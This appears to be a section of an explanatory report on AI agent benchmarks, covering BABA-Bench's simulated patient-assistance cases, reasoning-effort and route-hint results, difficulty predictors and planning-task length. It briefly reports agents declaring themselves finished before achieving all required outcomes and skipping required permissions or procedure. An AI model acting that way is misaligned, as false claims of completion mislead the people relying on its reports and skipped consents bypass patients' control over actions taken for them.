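In *BABA-Bench*, Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) gave agents this kind of help in a more realistic setting. They built 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient obtain something, such as a new walker. The agent must find out whom to contact, collect facts from insurers, clinics and suppliers, and get the patient's consent. Many cases also contain delays, deadlines and misleading contacts. A run passes only if the agent achieves every required outcome without skipping a permission, acting without evidence or doing anything prohibited.

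The researchers changed one condition at a time for two models, with three runs per case.

| Condition | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Muse Spark 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 29.8% | 44.0% |
| Less reasoning | 10.6% | 17.0% |
| With a complete safe route | 91.5% | 97.2% |
| Without delays, deadlines and decoys | 22.0% | 32.6% |

With a complete route in the prompt, both models passed nearly every case. They could carry out a long procedure but usually couldn't find it themselves. Vasudevan and colleagues reasonably conclude that the main problem is finding the route. But the route supplies hidden information as well as a plan, because it tells the agent which people to contact, what evidence each step needs and which consents to obtain. The result therefore doesn't show that the problem is planning.

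Both models did slightly worse without the delays and decoys, which is surprising if delays make tasks hard. The researchers suggest that some of these obstacles gave agents useful information. The simulated clock also moves forward when the agent chooses to wait, so a delay mostly adds a step, whereas in the coffee shop it forces the agent to make further decisions before it sees a result.

Lower reasoning effort mainly made Muse Spark 1.2 follow procedure less carefully. The share of runs in which it achieved all the outcomes fell by 8.5 points, from 52.5% to 44.0%, while its pass rate fell by 27 points, so a test of outcomes alone would have missed most of the benefit of higher reasoning effort.

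Early stopping was common here too. Of the runs that didn't achieve every outcome, 71% ended because the agent declared itself finished, and only 21% reached the limit of 150 actions.

### Is a longer task a harder one?

Vasudevan and colleagues calculated a difficulty score for each case before any model attempted it. The score counts obstacles, people the agent can't contact at first, required actions and missing permissions. Pass rates were lower for cases with higher scores (correlation −0.58) and for cases with more steps in the safe route (−0.69). With 47 cases, the difference between these correlations may be due to chance, but a simple count of steps evidently predicted difficulty about as well as the more elaborate score.

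Neither predictor is reliable for a single case. Agents passed 74% of runs on a case with a "hard" score of 50 and a 12-step route, but only 12% on one with a "light" score of 15 and a 16-step route.

Solution length is a worse guide to difficulty when the tasks are of different kinds. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, tested models on 50 planning tasks whose shortest solutions range from two to 63 actions. They call length a poor proxy for difficulty because a long plan for carrying balls between rooms repeats one simple pattern, while a short plan for stacking blocks may require the agent to undo one part of the goal to achieve another. The hard monkey puzzle is similar, in that its main difficulty is seeing early that the monkey will need another box.

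Their tests also suggest a limit on how much the harness can improve success. When agents acted step by step, average success ranged from 5% to 37% across four models, but only from 19% to 23% across three agent designs. In the monkey puzzle, by contrast, changing the design raised success from 0% to 66%. The contrast is smaller than it appears, because the three designs in their tests were all versions of ReAct and none was like Basic. An impossible action also ended the trial immediately, so agents could not recover from it, and the models were older and had no special training in reasoning.

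An agent's ability to recover also affects how much hidden information lowers its success rate. In Huang and colleagues' coin-fetching tests, aggressive planners that could see how all the rooms connected solved every problem in one attempt. With the connections hidden, they still solved 99% because they could plan again after a rejected move, but they needed 3.7 attempts on average and three times as many output tokens. Success rate alone therefore understates how much hidden information affected these planners.
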